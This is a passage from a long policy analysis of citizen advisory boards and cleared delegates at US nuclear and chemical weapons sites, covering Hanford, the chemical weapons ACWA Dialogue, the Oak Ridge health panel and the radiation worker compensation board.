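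### Hanford's 326 pieces of advice

The Hanford board issued 326 pieces of advice in 32 years, according to Ryan Miller, a spokesperson for Washington State's Department of Ecology. He said the state had gained a great deal from the advice (King 2026, *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board*).

The count measures how much the board wrote, but not what happened afterwards. Each piece counts once, whether it is about traffic safety for commuting workers or the cleanup of the highly contaminated 324 Building. The board advised on both in 2025, its leaders wrote in the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *Board balances year of transitions with progress* (2026). The total would also rise if the board had to repeat advice that DOE had ignored.

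The pace of advice is no better a guide to what the board changed. According to the Hanford Advisory Board's *Executive Meeting Summary* (1999), the board adopted Advice #100 in September 1999, less than six years after it started. The next 226 pieces of advice took almost 27 years. The board may have slowed because it lost energy or influence, or because it settled its basic positions early and then chose fewer subjects.

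The clearest case of the agencies accepting a request came before the board issued any numbered advice. Bradbury and Branch report that the first members would join only if the board could set its own agenda, control its spending, have some independent staff and get answers from senior managers. DOE, EPA and the state wanted a board and had hired mediators to find out what would persuade people to join. They agreed to the conditions, and in 1998 members generally said that the agencies had kept their word. This is good evidence of influence, because the request was specific and the members could have refused to join, but the request concerned how the board would work, not how DOE would clean up Hanford.

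The board had less success with privatization, a policy under which private companies would finance and run treatment plants and DOE would pay them for the treated waste. Members told Bradbury and Branch that DOE had not followed their advice on this and other major management issues. DOE went ahead with the policy against the board's advice, and by the end of 1998 BNFL held the contract for turning tank waste into glass. The advice could still have affected details of the contract, which the members' complaint does not address.

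Advice that DOE rejects may also influence a regulator. Besides DOE, the Hanford board has advised EPA and the state, which are both parties to the legal agreement that sets the cleanup's milestones. Miller said the state valued hearing a consensus from such varied interests. Tracing Hanford advice therefore requires checking the regulators' decisions too, at least for the years before August 2026, when DOE announced that it intended to end the three-agency arrangement.

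### What the evaluations found

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for DOE, has carried out two broad studies of the boards. For the 1999 study, Bradbury and Branch visited nine boards between March and December 1998. They watched meetings, read records and interviewed members, officials and support staff for about an hour each. Scheduling problems kept them from visiting Fernald, so the study leaves out the board with the best-known success.

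One study of the cleanup boards identified six factors that affected how well a board worked: the community around it, its membership, its commitment to consensus, its internal procedures, its contact with the public, and the engagement of the Department of Energy (DOE) and the regulators. Boards had an easier time at sites where cleanup was the only mission. Where weapons work continued, members were more likely to disagree about what the board should discuss. It also helped when a senior DOE manager attended regularly and explained why the department had rejected advice.

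Bradbury and Branch studied the quality of the boards' discussions and deliberately did not examine how many recommendations DOE used. They reasoned that a community is more likely to accept advice on which very different people agree. That is plausible, but DOE can still ignore the advice of a board that holds excellent discussions.

For the 2003 study, Bradbury and colleagues visited seven sites, this time including Fernald, between January and June 2002. They interviewed a range of people who knew the programs well and asked them directly about influence. The interviewees reported "mixed results" in influencing important decisions. No board member said DOE ignored the board's advice, but some doubted that it had led to significant change, and some people said they had achieved more by going to court. At almost every site, interviewees worried that DOE headquarters was taking over decisions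 from the local managers whom the boards advised.

Bradbury and colleagues also concluded that open information was a precondition for everything else the boards did. At Fernald, members praised DOE staff for showing them drafts. At Paducah, Kentucky, news reports in 2000 revealed contamination that had not been public, and the board then took a more active role in the community. A board that lacks such facts can miss the most important problem even if all its recommendations are accepted.

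These findings rest mostly on what participants told the researchers. Participants know things that the records leave out, but they also have a motive to believe that their years of unpaid work made a difference. Measuring the boards' influence would require comparing DOE's plans before and after a sample of recommendations, and neither study did this.

In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford compared 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions. They scored the cases against five goals, including whether public values entered the decision and whether trust in the agency grew. The way an agency ran the process, especially how responsive it was and how well people deliberated, mattered more than the type of issue or the history of conflict. The sample included only cases that other researchers had chosen to write up, so it may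 contain too many striking successes and failures.

In a later study of the Hanford board, Sager and Zakaras (2014) analyzed its formal advice and interviewed members and officials to assess whether it made DOE accountable to local people. They argued that the board's design was promising, despite widespread skepticism about citizen advisory boards.

### Advice in favor of more work

Slides from the April 2026 meeting of the boards' chairs, published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), suggest that a board with influence will not necessarily restrain the site it advises. The Savannah River board listed "Reactivation of H-Canyon", a plant that chemically processes nuclear material, among its recommendations. Its other interests included recovering uranium there and restarting the associated HB Line. The board presented this recommendation to the other chairs even though DOE had removed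 nuclear materials from the charter's list of subjects only weeks earlier.

Other boards also favored new activity. The Paducah board supported rapid cleanup alongside new industry on the site. The Portsmouth board praised DOE for helping secure the region's economy through a power station and an AI data center. It also asked DOE to help pay for planning the roads, housing and services the projects would need.

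These are legitimate views for residents to hold. Many people near a weapons site depend on it for work. According to Bradbury and Branch, Hanford accounted directly or indirectly for an estimated 36 percent of non-farm jobs in two neighboring counties in the late 1990s. A board that reflects its community will sometimes ask for more work at the site, including work that creates new waste. If DOE restarts H-Canyon, the board will be able to record another accepted recommendation, and anyone assessing its influence will again need to check what DOE had planned before the board asked.

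## Panels that relied on a few people with access

Every member of a cleanup board reads the same public documents. Other bodies have let a few delegates see restricted information on behalf of the rest. An agency that would never open its files to thirty people may open them to four. The other twenty-six then have to rely on the delegates' report, which they cannot check against the evidence.

How far a panel should rely on its delegates' report depends partly on who chose the delegates, since an agency can pick people who are unlikely to object. It also depends on whether the delegates may describe the evidence to the rest of the panel. If they may say only that they were satisfied, the other members can't debate the evidence and can only decide whether to believe them. A report deserves more trust if someone else can check it, such as an independent reviewer with the same access or a historian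 who reads the records after their release.

The task also matters. Someone with no scientific training can sit in a meeting and tell whether officials are following rules the whole group agreed on, but vouching that a secret chemical did not harm the neighbors is much harder.

### The dispute over burning chemical weapons

The United States once had about 30,600 tons of nerve and mustard agents at eight sites on the mainland and one in the Pacific, according to the National Academies. The Army planned to burn them in incinerators at the storage sites because federal law prohibited moving the weapons across the country. One of the sites was the Blue Grass Army Depot in Madison County, Kentucky. Some people who lived near the depot did not know that it held chemical weapons.

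The sociologist Robert Futrell interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed, and the National Academies' *Chronology of Events at the Blue Grass Army Depot to the Present* (2015) draws on his work. At an early public meeting, a woman asked what would be left after the Army burned the weapons. One participant recalled that the officials could not answer, and that people then began to think harder about whether the plan was a bad idea. Another said the Army's engineers treated residents as "stupid hayseeds" and could not explain why neutralization, which breaks down the agents chemically, would not work. Futrell concluded that the Army controlled information tightly and let technical experts dominate the decisions. Residents came to believe the Army was consulting them only because the law required it.

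The opponents soon began to work through official channels. Futrell (1997), in *Citizen-State Interaction and Technical Controversy*, argued that federal environmental law gave them these channels for objecting, and that the channels shaped their campaign. Once officials accepted that the dispute was technical, the opponents had to recruit experts and collect their own scientific data. Errors and breakdowns in the disposal program also gave them evidence.

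The Chemical Weapons Working Group formed in 1991 as a coalition with members from all nine storage sites. Some members at first wanted to send the weapons to Utah. After talking with activists there, they decided that this would be unfair to people in Utah, and the coalition called for destroying the weapons where they were stored, without incineration. By the time the government offered some of these people a place inside the program, they had years of experience with the subject.

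Congress made that offer possible in 1996. It ordered the Department of Defense to have a manager from outside the Army's existing disposal program assess alternatives to incineration, and provided $40 million to demonstrate at least two of them. The department could not commit money to building incinerators in Kentucky or at the depot in Pueblo, Colorado, until it had reported the results. The new program was called Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment (ACWA). An "assembled" weapon contained explosives or propellant as well as chemical agent.

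### The citizens' technical team

The program manager hired the Keystone Center, the nonprofit mediator that had also run the talks that led to DOE's cleanup boards, to bring together a group called the Dialogue. One National Academies account puts its size at 32 and another at 35. Its members included the program manager and people from the affected communities, national citizens' groups, state regulators, tribes, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Defense. The department paid the outside members' travel expenses but no salary. The group met 13 times over five years.

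The Dialogue helped write the social and technical criteria for judging technologies. In July 1997 the department asked companies to propose complete systems for destroying the weapons. The evaluators would apply the criteria to competing bids in a closed room, which was a problem for members who had distrusted the Army for years. Doug Hindman, a Dialogue participant who later chaired Kentucky's citizens' commission on the weapons, told the National Academies that members wanted to be sure nobody would "tweak" the criteria during the closed evaluation.

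Four members of the Dialogue and a consultant who gave them technical help therefore joined a Citizens' Advisory Technical Team. They signed confidentiality agreements and sat in on the closed deliberations, where they could watch the program's staff score each proposal, weight the criteria and rank the technologies. The team did not do any of the ranking. Its members also monitored the procurement directly, and they had a larger role after the demonstration tests, when they helped evaluate the results.

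The information was restricted mainly for commercial reasons. The companies were competing for a government contract with processes they had developed, and a leak could have helped a rival or given a losing bidder grounds to complain. The National Academies describe the meetings the team attended but do not list the documents it read, so it is unclear how much of each company's proprietary design the four citizens saw.

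According to Hindman, the team's members could not tell the Dialogue exactly what had happened, but they could give their impressions of whether the process had been legitimate. Those impressions contained very little information about the technologies. They were still useful because the Dialogue's members had helped write the criteria and mostly wanted to know whether the evaluators had used them as intended. The four observers could compare what they saw with those written criteria.

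The way the team was chosen is harder to defend, because the program manager chose the people who would watch his own staff. Hindman said that "the government selected" the four members. The National Research Council's *Public Involvement* (2002) states that the program manager established the team to work with the technical staff and report back to citizens' groups and the whole Dialogue. He could choose only from the Dialogue, however, which included well-known opponents of incineration, and a team that the opponents rejected would have been of little use to him.

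Congress had required the program to coordinate with the National Research Council, which set up a separate committee of scientists and engineers. Members of the citizens' team attended all of the committee's meetings and shared their opinions. The committee examined the proposals of all seven companies that had passed the first screening, visited their sites and published its assessment of each in *Review and Evaluation of Alternative Technologies for Demilitarization of Assembled Chemical Weapons* (1999). A Dialogue member who had signed nothing could therefore read an independent assessment of every technology, but not of how the program's staff had scored them.

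### What the team changed

The Department of Defense chose three of the seven proposals for demonstration, from Burns and Roe, General Atomics and Parsons-AlliedSignal. No evidence suggests that the citizens' team changed the choice. The team had no part in the ranking, so it could have changed the outcome only by objecting. The department always made the final decision, as Irene Kornelly, who chaired Colorado's citizens' commission, acknowledged in her *Statement to the Nineteenth Session of the States Parties* (2014) to the international body that oversees chemical disarmament. She recalled that Dialogue members had helped develop the criteria, vet the proposals and preserve the program's funding in Congress, but "weren't always successful".

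The team did not cause the turn away from incineration either. Congress had frozen the money for the two incinerators before the team existed, and the National Academies attribute the program's creation largely to local opposition expressed through Kentucky's members of Congress. *Disposal, Destruction and Disarmament*, which compares how the United States dealt with its chemical weapons and its surplus plutonium, gives citizens even less credit. It argues that the chemical program was better able to adapt because of the characteristics of the organizations that ran it.

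The team probably contributed most by helping people accept the result. Hindman said its purpose was to give the Dialogue full confidence in the process by the time it narrowed the options. Participants, Army staff and congressional aides later praised the Dialogue, and Keystone's staff reported more trust on almost every side. Most of these people had put years of work into it, and Keystone was describing its own project, but their praise is more convincing because many of the citizens had previously been willing to fight the Army for a decade. Kentucky and Colorado both got plants whose main process was not incineration, and the last weapon in the declared US stockpile was destroyed in July 2023, according to MRIGlobal's *Chemical Threat Destruction and New Methodologies*.

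Futrell went further in *Technical Adversarialism and Participatory Collaboration in the U.S. Chemical Weapons Disposal Program* (2003). He compared the program's years of conflict with its years of cooperation and concluded that collaboration between citizens and experts can produce decisions that are technically safer and politically easier to carry out. Comparing two periods of the same program is a good way to hold the weapons and the communities constant. But Congress had changed the program's manager, legal instructions and budget at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of collaboration, let alone that of four observers.

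Another Army program, the "non-stockpile" program for chemical warfare materiel outside the main stockpile, offers a rough comparison. Keystone also facilitated a citizens' group for this program, called the Core Group, which met twice a year to exchange information and had no equivalent of the technical team. People interviewed by the National Research Council praised the Army for being more open, but some said citizens still had too few ways to influence decisions, and citizen representatives cited the ACWA Dialogue as the model to follow. Even so, Core Group members helped persuade regulators, local officials and skeptical residents to accept a mobile destruction system at Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado. This suggests that a group can build some trust without access to closed meetings, at least when nobody is asking it to vouch for what happened in them.

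### Cleared members at Oak Ridge

Dose reconstruction panels faced a different problem, because the restricted information was about the harm itself. A dose reconstruction estimates how much of a contaminant people took in years earlier, from old records, measurements and models of how the contaminant traveled. (Compensation programs for nuclear workers use the same method for exposures on the job.)

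In 1991 DOE agreed to pay Tennessee to study whether releases from its Oak Ridge plants had harmed people nearby. The state's health department received about $14 million, hired the contractors and appointed the 12-member Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel to supervise them. The panel's final report, *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health*, appeared in December 1999.

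The panel mixed experts with local people, and some members were both. Jacqueline Holloway, who represented the plants' workers, had been a union health and safety representative at the laboratory and served as a county commissioner. Ralph Hutchison, a pastor who coordinated the Oak Ridge Environmental Peace Alliance, was a member for most of the panel's existence. Robert Peelle had worked at the laboratory for 37 years as a nuclear physicist, and had also been a county commissioner and the first chair of the local cleanup board. The other members were university scientists and officials, including one from DOE, the agency whose releases the panel was studying.

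Early in its work, the panel found that DOE still classified key facts about the mercury that its Y-12 weapons plant had used to separate lithium isotopes in the 1950s and 1960s. DOE also classified much about how the K-25 plant had enriched uranium, as well as the names of some substances used to make weapon parts at Y-12. The study could hardly assess the danger of those substances in public without naming them.

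The members who held active Q clearances formed a subcommittee. They occasionally asked for classified meetings with cleared DOE and contractor staff, and afterwards told the full panel the "general nature" of the discussions. They also asked DOE to consider declassifying specific facts that mattered for public health.

The delegates were members who already had clearances. This saved months of new background investigations, but people in Oak Ridge usually get a Q clearance by working for DOE or one of its contractors. A resident who distrusted the plants might reasonably have wanted a delegate who had never done so. The subcommittee's reports were also too general for the other members to check, and much of its information came from the staff of the agency it was studying.

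As the first phase of the study ended in 1993, the panel argued about whether to add a classified supplement to its reports. Leaving out relevant facts would weaken the study, and a supplement would at least put them on record. But most residents could never have read it, and several members believed the panel could not keep the public's trust if it withheld anything relevant because it was secret. The panel decided it did not need a formal supplement and would rely on getting the facts released.

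### Searching the records and opening them

Delegates who only attend briefings learn what officials choose to tell them. At Oak Ridge, the study's contractors also spent more than 15,000 hours systematically searching 44 collections of files, with one analyst working on site full time. They formally documented 151 interviews with current and former employees.

*Expanded Discussion of the Systematic Document Search Component* describes the search collection by collection. Five of the seven at Y-12 contained classified documents, so analysts could not have searched them fully without clearances. The procedure depended on the size and condition of a collection:

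- Where a database listed fewer than 1,000 documents, the analysts went through the whole list. They searched longer lists by keyword.
- In the laboratory's main records center, which held about 6,000 cubic feet of unclassified files, the database descriptions were too vague to rely on. The analysts opened about 2,400 boxes. For a run of similar boxes they usually opened 20 to 30 percent, and if those looked useful, they opened the rest.
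- Laboratory staff removed names and social security numbers from a sample of personnel and medical files before the analysts read them. The analysts did not review the Ethics Office's boxes, which required separate permission.
- When boxes were missing from the shelves, the analysts tried to trace them. They found that the laboratory had destroyed 74 of the missing records, including some laboratory data sheets.

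To test their work, the analysts also read 11 boxes of daily logs at the National Archives in Maryland and checked that the study had considered every incident in them. S. R. Sapirie, who managed the Oak Ridge operations for DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had kept the logs. He wrote mostly about budgets and projects, but he noted releases that were large or expensive enough to reach him. The check could therefore reveal a large accident that the analysts had overlooked, but not a small leak that continued for years without coming to his attention.

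The Oak Ridge search went well beyond what a few cleared members could have learned from meetings. However, the Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel overstated the result when it concluded that the search had guaranteed the completeness of the studies. Boxes were sampled, records had been destroyed, and the panel itself described the information on past uranium releases as very incomplete.

DOE then declassified the information in stages. In 1994 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began a nationwide review of classified information, and within six months DOE had disclosed how much mercury it had assembled at Y-12, about 24 million pounds. In December 1997 her successor, Federico Peña, announced that DOE would declassify the names of all the materials used at its sites. By the end of the study, DOE had declassified everything the panel needed, and the contractors' final reports included it.

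The panel credited its own "sustained and successful efforts" to persuade DOE and also praised the department. Both probably deserve some credit. The subcommittee had asked for specific facts before the national review started, and DOE released one of the most important early in the review. But O'Leary was opening records across the weapons complex, so some of this information would probably have come out without the panel.

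### What the Oak Ridge panel found

The panel concluded that the releases had probably hurt some people. The contractors made full estimates for four kinds of release:

| Release | People most at risk | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive iodine from the laboratory, 1944 to 1956 | Young children, especially girls, who drank milk from a family cow or goat | Between 6 and about 80 extra thyroid cancers within 24 miles |
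| Mercury from Y-12, mainly in the 1950s and 1960s | Unborn children whose mothers often ate local fish | Doses above the highest level known to be harmless, for a number "nearer to 100 than to 1,000" |
| PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals | People who ate a lot of local fish | Fewer than three extra cancers |
| Radioactive waste in White Oak Creek | People who ate fish caught just downstream | Less than one extra cancer |

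The independent study raised DOE's estimates of both mercury and early uranium releases. The contractors calculated that Y-12 had lost about 350,000 pounds of mercury to the air and the local creek, about 60,000 pounds more than a DOE task force had reported in the 1980s. But even on the most cautious assumptions, none of the substances whose names DOE had kept secret needed further study. Residents would have had to take the cleared members' word for this before the names were public, but afterwards they could look up the substances and the calculations themselves.

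Because the data were open, people could also argue about the study's remaining weaknesses. The Scarboro neighborhood, a Black community less than half a mile from Y-12, had no air monitor during the years of highest releases, so the contractors had to estimate how much uranium had crossed the ridge between the plant and the neighborhood. Their first model treated the land as flat and gave concentrations that were much too high. A majority of the panel then approved a method based on later air measurements and DOE's release figures. The estimated cancer risk was slightly below the level at which the panel would have given uranium priority for a full dose reconstruction. Anyone who doubts DOE's figures has reason to question that result. The panel recommended soil sampling and a test in which DOE would release a harmless tracer gas from Y-12 and measure where it went.

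Those were two of the panel's eight recommendations. It also advised DOE to keep monitoring mercury and uranium, and called for better state registries of cancer and birth defects, training for local doctors, and research on mixtures of contaminants. It advised against large studies of disease rates, because the effects were probably too small for such studies to detect. The panel asked DOE to index the documents behind the study and keep them in one secure place, since records tended to disappear when contractors changed. The state planned its own collection in Nashville, open to the public on request.

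At Hanford, a Technical Steering Panel had begun supervising a similar study in 1988. It combined independent scientists with representatives of Washington, Oregon, the region's tribes and the public. Tennessee had hired contractors through an open competition, but at Hanford the calculations were done by Battelle, the company that ran DOE's laboratory there, so doubts about the people doing the work extended to the organization itself. Both panels used openness to make up for such doubts. The Hanford panel also met in public, and the project placed its documents in a public reading room.

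### The human radiation experiments committee

In January 1994 President Clinton created the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, after newspaper reports that government-funded doctors had injected patients with plutonium during the 1940s. The bioethicist Ruth Faden led the 14-member committee. It could examine classified files on the public's behalf, but only one member, the citizen member Lois Norris, was there to provide a lay view. The others were mostly experts in medicine, radiation, ethics, history and law.

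The committee pressed agencies to find and declassify records of the experiments. In one of the best-known records, a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told officials to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The committee published its final report in October 1995, and its collected records went to the National Archives. Readers who doubted its conclusions could check the documents without having to know or trust Norris or Faden. The memo is a reason to want such a check, because it shows that officials used secrecy to protect the government's reputation.

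### Whether delegates drift

Delegates who spend years among officials may come to see a program as the officials do. They learn the vocabulary, make friends and understand why a demand that sounded simple is expensive. Their neighbors do not share this experience and may never hear about much of it, particularly if the delegates have promised not to describe what they saw.

Kentucky offers some evidence of this. After the Dialogue ended, two former members, Hindman and Craig Williams, became leaders of the local citizens' bodies that advised on the destruction plant. Williams had helped found the national campaign against incineration. The citizens' bodies came to accept two pieces of equipment that the program adopted, a chamber for destroying weapons with explosives and a thermal oxidizer for treating metal parts. In the National Academies' *Stakeholder Interests and Issues* (2015), Williams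 says that nobody in the community would have accepted either one 15 years earlier.

The public had largely stopped paying attention. When a National Academies committee held an advertised public meeting near the plant in January 2015, one member of the public came. Williams and the plant's outreach staff said that residents saw no need to attend because they trusted the citizens' leaders to represent them. They may be right, but the low attendance could also mean that residents had lost interest. The National Academies observe that residents did not appear to view the leaders with the healthy skepticism that the leaders, despite their trust, kept toward the Army.

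However, the change of mind over the explosive chamber looks more like learning than capture. X-rays showed that about 60 percent of the mustard shells would not drain properly, so processing them as planned would have put workers in extra danger. The citizens' bodies studied the problem for two and a half years before they agreed, and they could give their neighbors a reason that the neighbors could judge. The leaders also kept opposing the Army where they thought it was wrong. They still objected to sending the plant's liquid waste to other communities, except as a last resort.

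Critics of delegation might say that Kentucky is an easy case, because by 2015 the leaders could explain most of their reasons in public. Drift is harder to detect in a delegate who is allowed to share only an impression. If one of the four observers on the technical team had grown too comfortable with the program's staff, the rest of the Dialogue would have heard the same reassurance that an alert observer might have given.

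A group could reduce this danger by choosing its own delegates and replacing them regularly. This is a sensible precaution, but these cases provide little evidence of whether it works. The program manager set up the technical team, existing clearances determined who sat on the Oak Ridge subcommittee, and the president appointed the radiation experiments committee. In Kentucky, the governor appointed the main citizens' commission. Its members tried to correct for that in 2003 by creating a wider board with people from hospitals, schools, civic groups and local government, which brought in more viewpoints. However, even a delegate freely chosen by the neighbors could still change after taking the seat.

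There is better evidence for releasing the records later. This worked at Oak Ridge because DOE declassified the facts while the study was still under way, so the panel could put them in its final reports. Delegates who expect their neighbors to read the files one day also have a reason to report carefully now. But release may come too late to help the people who needed the information. Y-12 lost most of its mercury in the 1950s and 1960s, and DOE did not disclose the full amount it had assembled there until the 1990s, when the children most at risk were already adults.

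## A board whose members can hold nuclear clearances

The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, which includes worker members, checks the science behind the program that compensates sick nuclear weapons workers. Congress gave everyone on the board the legal right to apply for a Q clearance, which allows access to nuclear secrets. The Oak Ridge panel had to rely on members who already held active Q clearances.

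The president established the board on December 7, 2000, according to *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health*, from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which estimates the workers' radiation doses. NIOSH lists nine members. Five are physicians or scientists, and a sixth works for New Mexico as an ombudsman for claimants. The other three are retired nuclear workers, who are lay members because they bring the workers' perspective. They are Josie Beach, a chemical operator at Hanford; Bradley Clawson, who handled nuclear fuel in Idaho; and David Pompa, a union representative who spent 41 years at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas.

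### Estimating doses decades later

The program pays $150,000 plus medical costs for a cancer that radiation probably caused. Usually, NIOSH estimates how much radiation the worker received, and the claim succeeds if that estimate implies at least a 50 percent probability that the radiation caused the cancer.

The best evidence of a worker's radiation dose is the worker's own record, such as film badge readings or tests for uranium in urine. Many workers have no such record, so NIOSH uses a coworker model, which assigns them a dose based on results from workers the plant did monitor. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, only 10 to 12 percent of claimants would rely on their own urine tests, and the rest would depend at least partly on a coworker model, according to the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Summary Minutes of the Thirty-fifth Meeting* (2006).

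A coworker model requires choosing where to rank a worker who has no monitoring results among those who do. Half of the monitored workers had results above the 50th percentile, and one in 20 had results above the 95th. The board's technical reviewers doubted that the 50th percentile was fair to Y-12's pipefitters, plumbers and steamfitters, who moved around the plant and may have had higher exposures than average. The choice of percentile can determine whether a claim reaches the 50 percent threshold.

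Sometimes the records are too poor for any estimate. Workers or their survivors can then petition to join the Special Exposure Cohort, a group of workers whom the program compensates without estimating their doses. The petition has to pass a test with two parts:

1. It is not feasible to estimate the workers' radiation doses with sufficient accuracy.
2. There is a reasonable likelihood that the radiation endangered their health.

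NIOSH evaluates the petition, and the board then makes its own recommendation to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Secretary decides, and Congress has 30 days to reject any class the Secretary adds. Workers in the class qualify for payment if they have one of 22 listed cancers and, in most cases, worked at the site for at least 250 days.

Joining a class makes a large difference to a claimant. Cold War Patriots, a group that supports former nuclear workers, put the approval rate for claims that went through dose reconstruction at around 30 percent in April 2022 (*Summary*, 2022).

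### The right to see records

The board's statute, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7384o*, requires a balance of scientific, medical and worker perspectives. It also has three provisions on secrecy:

- The Secretary of Energy must give members, staff and the board's contractors the chance to apply for any clearance that is appropriate.
- The Secretary "should" decide within 180 days of receiving a complete application, and must tell Congress each year how many applications DOE granted and denied.
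- The Secretary must provide "any information that the Board considers relevant", including Restricted Data and records that privacy law protects.

The last provision is unusually strong because ordinary advisory committees have no such right and because the board itself judges what information is relevant. But DOE must provide the information "in accordance with law", so the usual rules about clearances and need to know still apply.

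The 180-day limit is much weaker because "should" doesn't require DOE to meet it. DOE's 2009 security plan, which covers board members, warned that waits could be up to twice as long. A member who joined the board during a dispute over weapons work could therefore miss most of it while waiting to read the evidence.

Clearance holders also needed secure places to work. The Department of Energy provided computers for classified drafts in only four places: Richland in Washington State, Oak Ridge, Livermore in California and Germantown in Maryland. Teams visiting a site had to arrange secure rooms for reading, talking and storing notes, preferably with a month's notice.

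The plan also restricted interviews with former workers, who are often the only people who remember an accident or an undocumented shortcut. If a worker expected to discuss classified subjects, the interviewer needed a Q clearance and a secure room, and nobody could record the conversation. A DOE official could allow interviews elsewhere for workers too old or ill to travel, but only case by case.

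If DOE's review of a team's notes, drafts or reports found classified information, the department promised to suggest unclassified wording that made the same point. An author who followed DOE's decision was safe even if DOE later reversed it, but ignoring the decision could lead to a security inquiry and possibly punishment. DOE had no part in deciding claims, but its sites had caused many of the exposures, so it was editing evidence about its own past conduct.

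Classification review could also delay the workers' own evidence. At the January 2006 meeting, board member James Melius asked why Glenn Bell, a union representative, had received no response to comments he made two years earlier. A NIOSH official explained that Bell's submission included maps of the site, which a classification officer had to check before anyone could post it online.

Later problems had less to do with the law than with access to records. During the pandemic, petitions to add classes were delayed because their records needed classification review and some sites had limited access to their files, according to Cold War Patriots' *Radiation Advisory Board Held Its 135th Meeting Virtually*. In April 2022 the program's database of site records was still offline while technicians checked it for security weaknesses.

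### The board's technical contractor

Even members with clearances can't review every site alone, so the board has its own contractor, S. Cohen and Associates (SC&A). Its radiation specialists interview workers, search old records and check NIOSH's methods, then present their findings to NIOSH, the board and the public. The statute gives the contractor the same access to restricted information as board members have.

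*Testimony of Richard D. Miller* (2006), given to a House subcommittee, describes this arrangement. Miller was well informed, having attended 32 of the board's first 34 public meetings, but he was also an advocate who worked for the Government Accountability Project, which helped claimants.

SC&A, for example, reviewed NIOSH's dose estimates for Hanford. NIOSH lacked good neutron measurements for the early years, so it estimated neutron doses from ordinary badge readings and the ratio of neutron dose to the dose those badges recorded. It based that ratio on just seven workers who had worn both types of film. NIOSH also assumed that the neutron film had caught only 28 percent of the exposure, so it multiplied the film's readings by 3.57. SC&A questioned whether seven people could represent such a large site. It also objected that most neutrons leaving the reactors had too little energy for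 the film to register, so the correction might be too small.

A retired chemical operator would be unlikely to find that problem in a technical report, but once SC&A had raised it, a lay member could ask why NIOSH had used only seven workers and judge whether the answer was good enough.

SC&A's findings sometimes went against claimants. According to Miller, it found that NIOSH had overestimated some doses and underestimated others, and it withdrew findings when NIOSH supplied more information. SC&A's staff could not review sites where they had worked on radiation safety, and the company could not bid for work from DOE or NIOSH during the contract. NIOSH's own contractor, Oak Ridge Associated Universities, had hired former managers of radiation programs to write reports about those same programs.

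But the board did not fully control SC&A. Miller said that in 2004 and 2005, NIOSH staff blocked the board from using SC&A to review petitions, calling this "scope creep". The NIOSH manager in charge of dose estimates also supervised SC&A's budget and was the board's designated federal officer, a role with power over its meetings. NIOSH's director later separated these jobs.

Funding for the board's contractor, SC&A, was also in dispute. The White House budget office proposed "constraints" on SC&A as part of a plan to limit the growth of compensation costs, and the Department of Labor left the contractor's budget line out of its request for fiscal year 2007. Congress had set aside $4.5 million for the board and its contractor in fiscal year 2006. By comparison, NIOSH's dose reconstruction contract had grown from $74 million to at least $200 million over five years.

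### The Iowa Army Ammunition Plant

From 1949 to 1974, workers on Line 1 of the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant, near Burlington, assembled and took apart nuclear weapons. Miller testified that they had handled more than 20 types. Before 1968 the plant monitored fewer than 3 percent of the workers for external radiation, and it never monitored what they inhaled or swallowed.

Weapon designs were a possible substitute for the missing measurements. If researchers know how much radioactive material a component contained and what surrounded it, they can calculate the radiation at a given distance. They still need to know how long each worker stood nearby and whether any material escaped. The designs were classified, so a petitioner could not check a calculation that depended on them.

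In April 2004, NIOSH approved a 58-page document on estimating doses at the plant, and it met with former workers that July. When the board considered the workers' petition in February 2005, a major revision of the document was still in classification review. Before the public could read NIOSH's latest methods, the board had to discuss whether the agency could estimate the doses.

NIOSH's *Iowa Ordnance Plant* dates the revision to March 14. The revised document had grown to 79 pages and included new data, new assumptions, and methods for estimating the doses of early workers whom the plant had not monitored. The petitioners could now read the released text, but not the weapon designs.

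The board met in Iowa that April. Governor Tom Vilsack urged it to support the workers, whom he called "Cold War heroes" (Vote Smart, *Governor Vilsack Backs Nuclear Weapons Workers in Their Requests for IIlness Compensation*, 2005). The board voted 11 to 0 and sent its recommendation to the Secretary on May 18. The Secretary designated the class two days later. Congress did not object, and the designation took effect on June 20.

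Miller testified that SC&A and board members had reviewed classified weapon design records and concluded that NIOSH could not reconstruct the doses. He did not say how many members had done so, but it was probably not all of them, since the board complained the following January that it had too few Q clearances. The other members would have had to rely on their cleared colleagues, much as the Oak Ridge panel had.

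According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Processing Claims for Iowa Army Ammunition Plant SEC Class, 1949* (2005), NIOSH determined that it lacked enough information to estimate either a maximum dose or a more precise one. Secrecy was not part of this official reason for the decision, which anyone could understand from the public facts about monitoring.

The classified records still probably mattered to the vote. Without them, members could have seen that the badge readings were missing, but someone had to examine the weapon designs to rule out using them to fill the gap. The evidence does not show that any member voted for the class because petitioners could not see the designs.

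Political pressure and sympathy for the workers may also have influenced the vote. SC&A's full 93-page review of the site document is dated June 2005, after the Secretary's decision, but the board may have heard its main findings earlier.

In July the board also supported a class for radiographers who had X-rayed explosive weapon parts at the plant from May 1948 to March 1949, according to the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Summary Minutes of the Thirty-first Meeting* (2005). NIOSH did not add workers employed from 1946 to April 1948, because no radioactive materials had yet arrived on Line 1. That December NIOSH cut the site document from 79 pages to 19, in light of the Secretary's decision that dose estimates were not feasible.

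The decision did not help everyone on Line 1. Under the Labor Department's instructions, workers with an unlisted cancer or too few days on the job could get a dose estimate only from their own monitoring records. If they had none, the department would deny the claim, even though the same lack of records had qualified other workers for payment.

### Secret records as grounds for a class

The Iowa decision left open a harder question. Members asked whether fairness would require the government to add the class if NIOSH could estimate the doses accurately, but only with records that the petitioners were not allowed to see.

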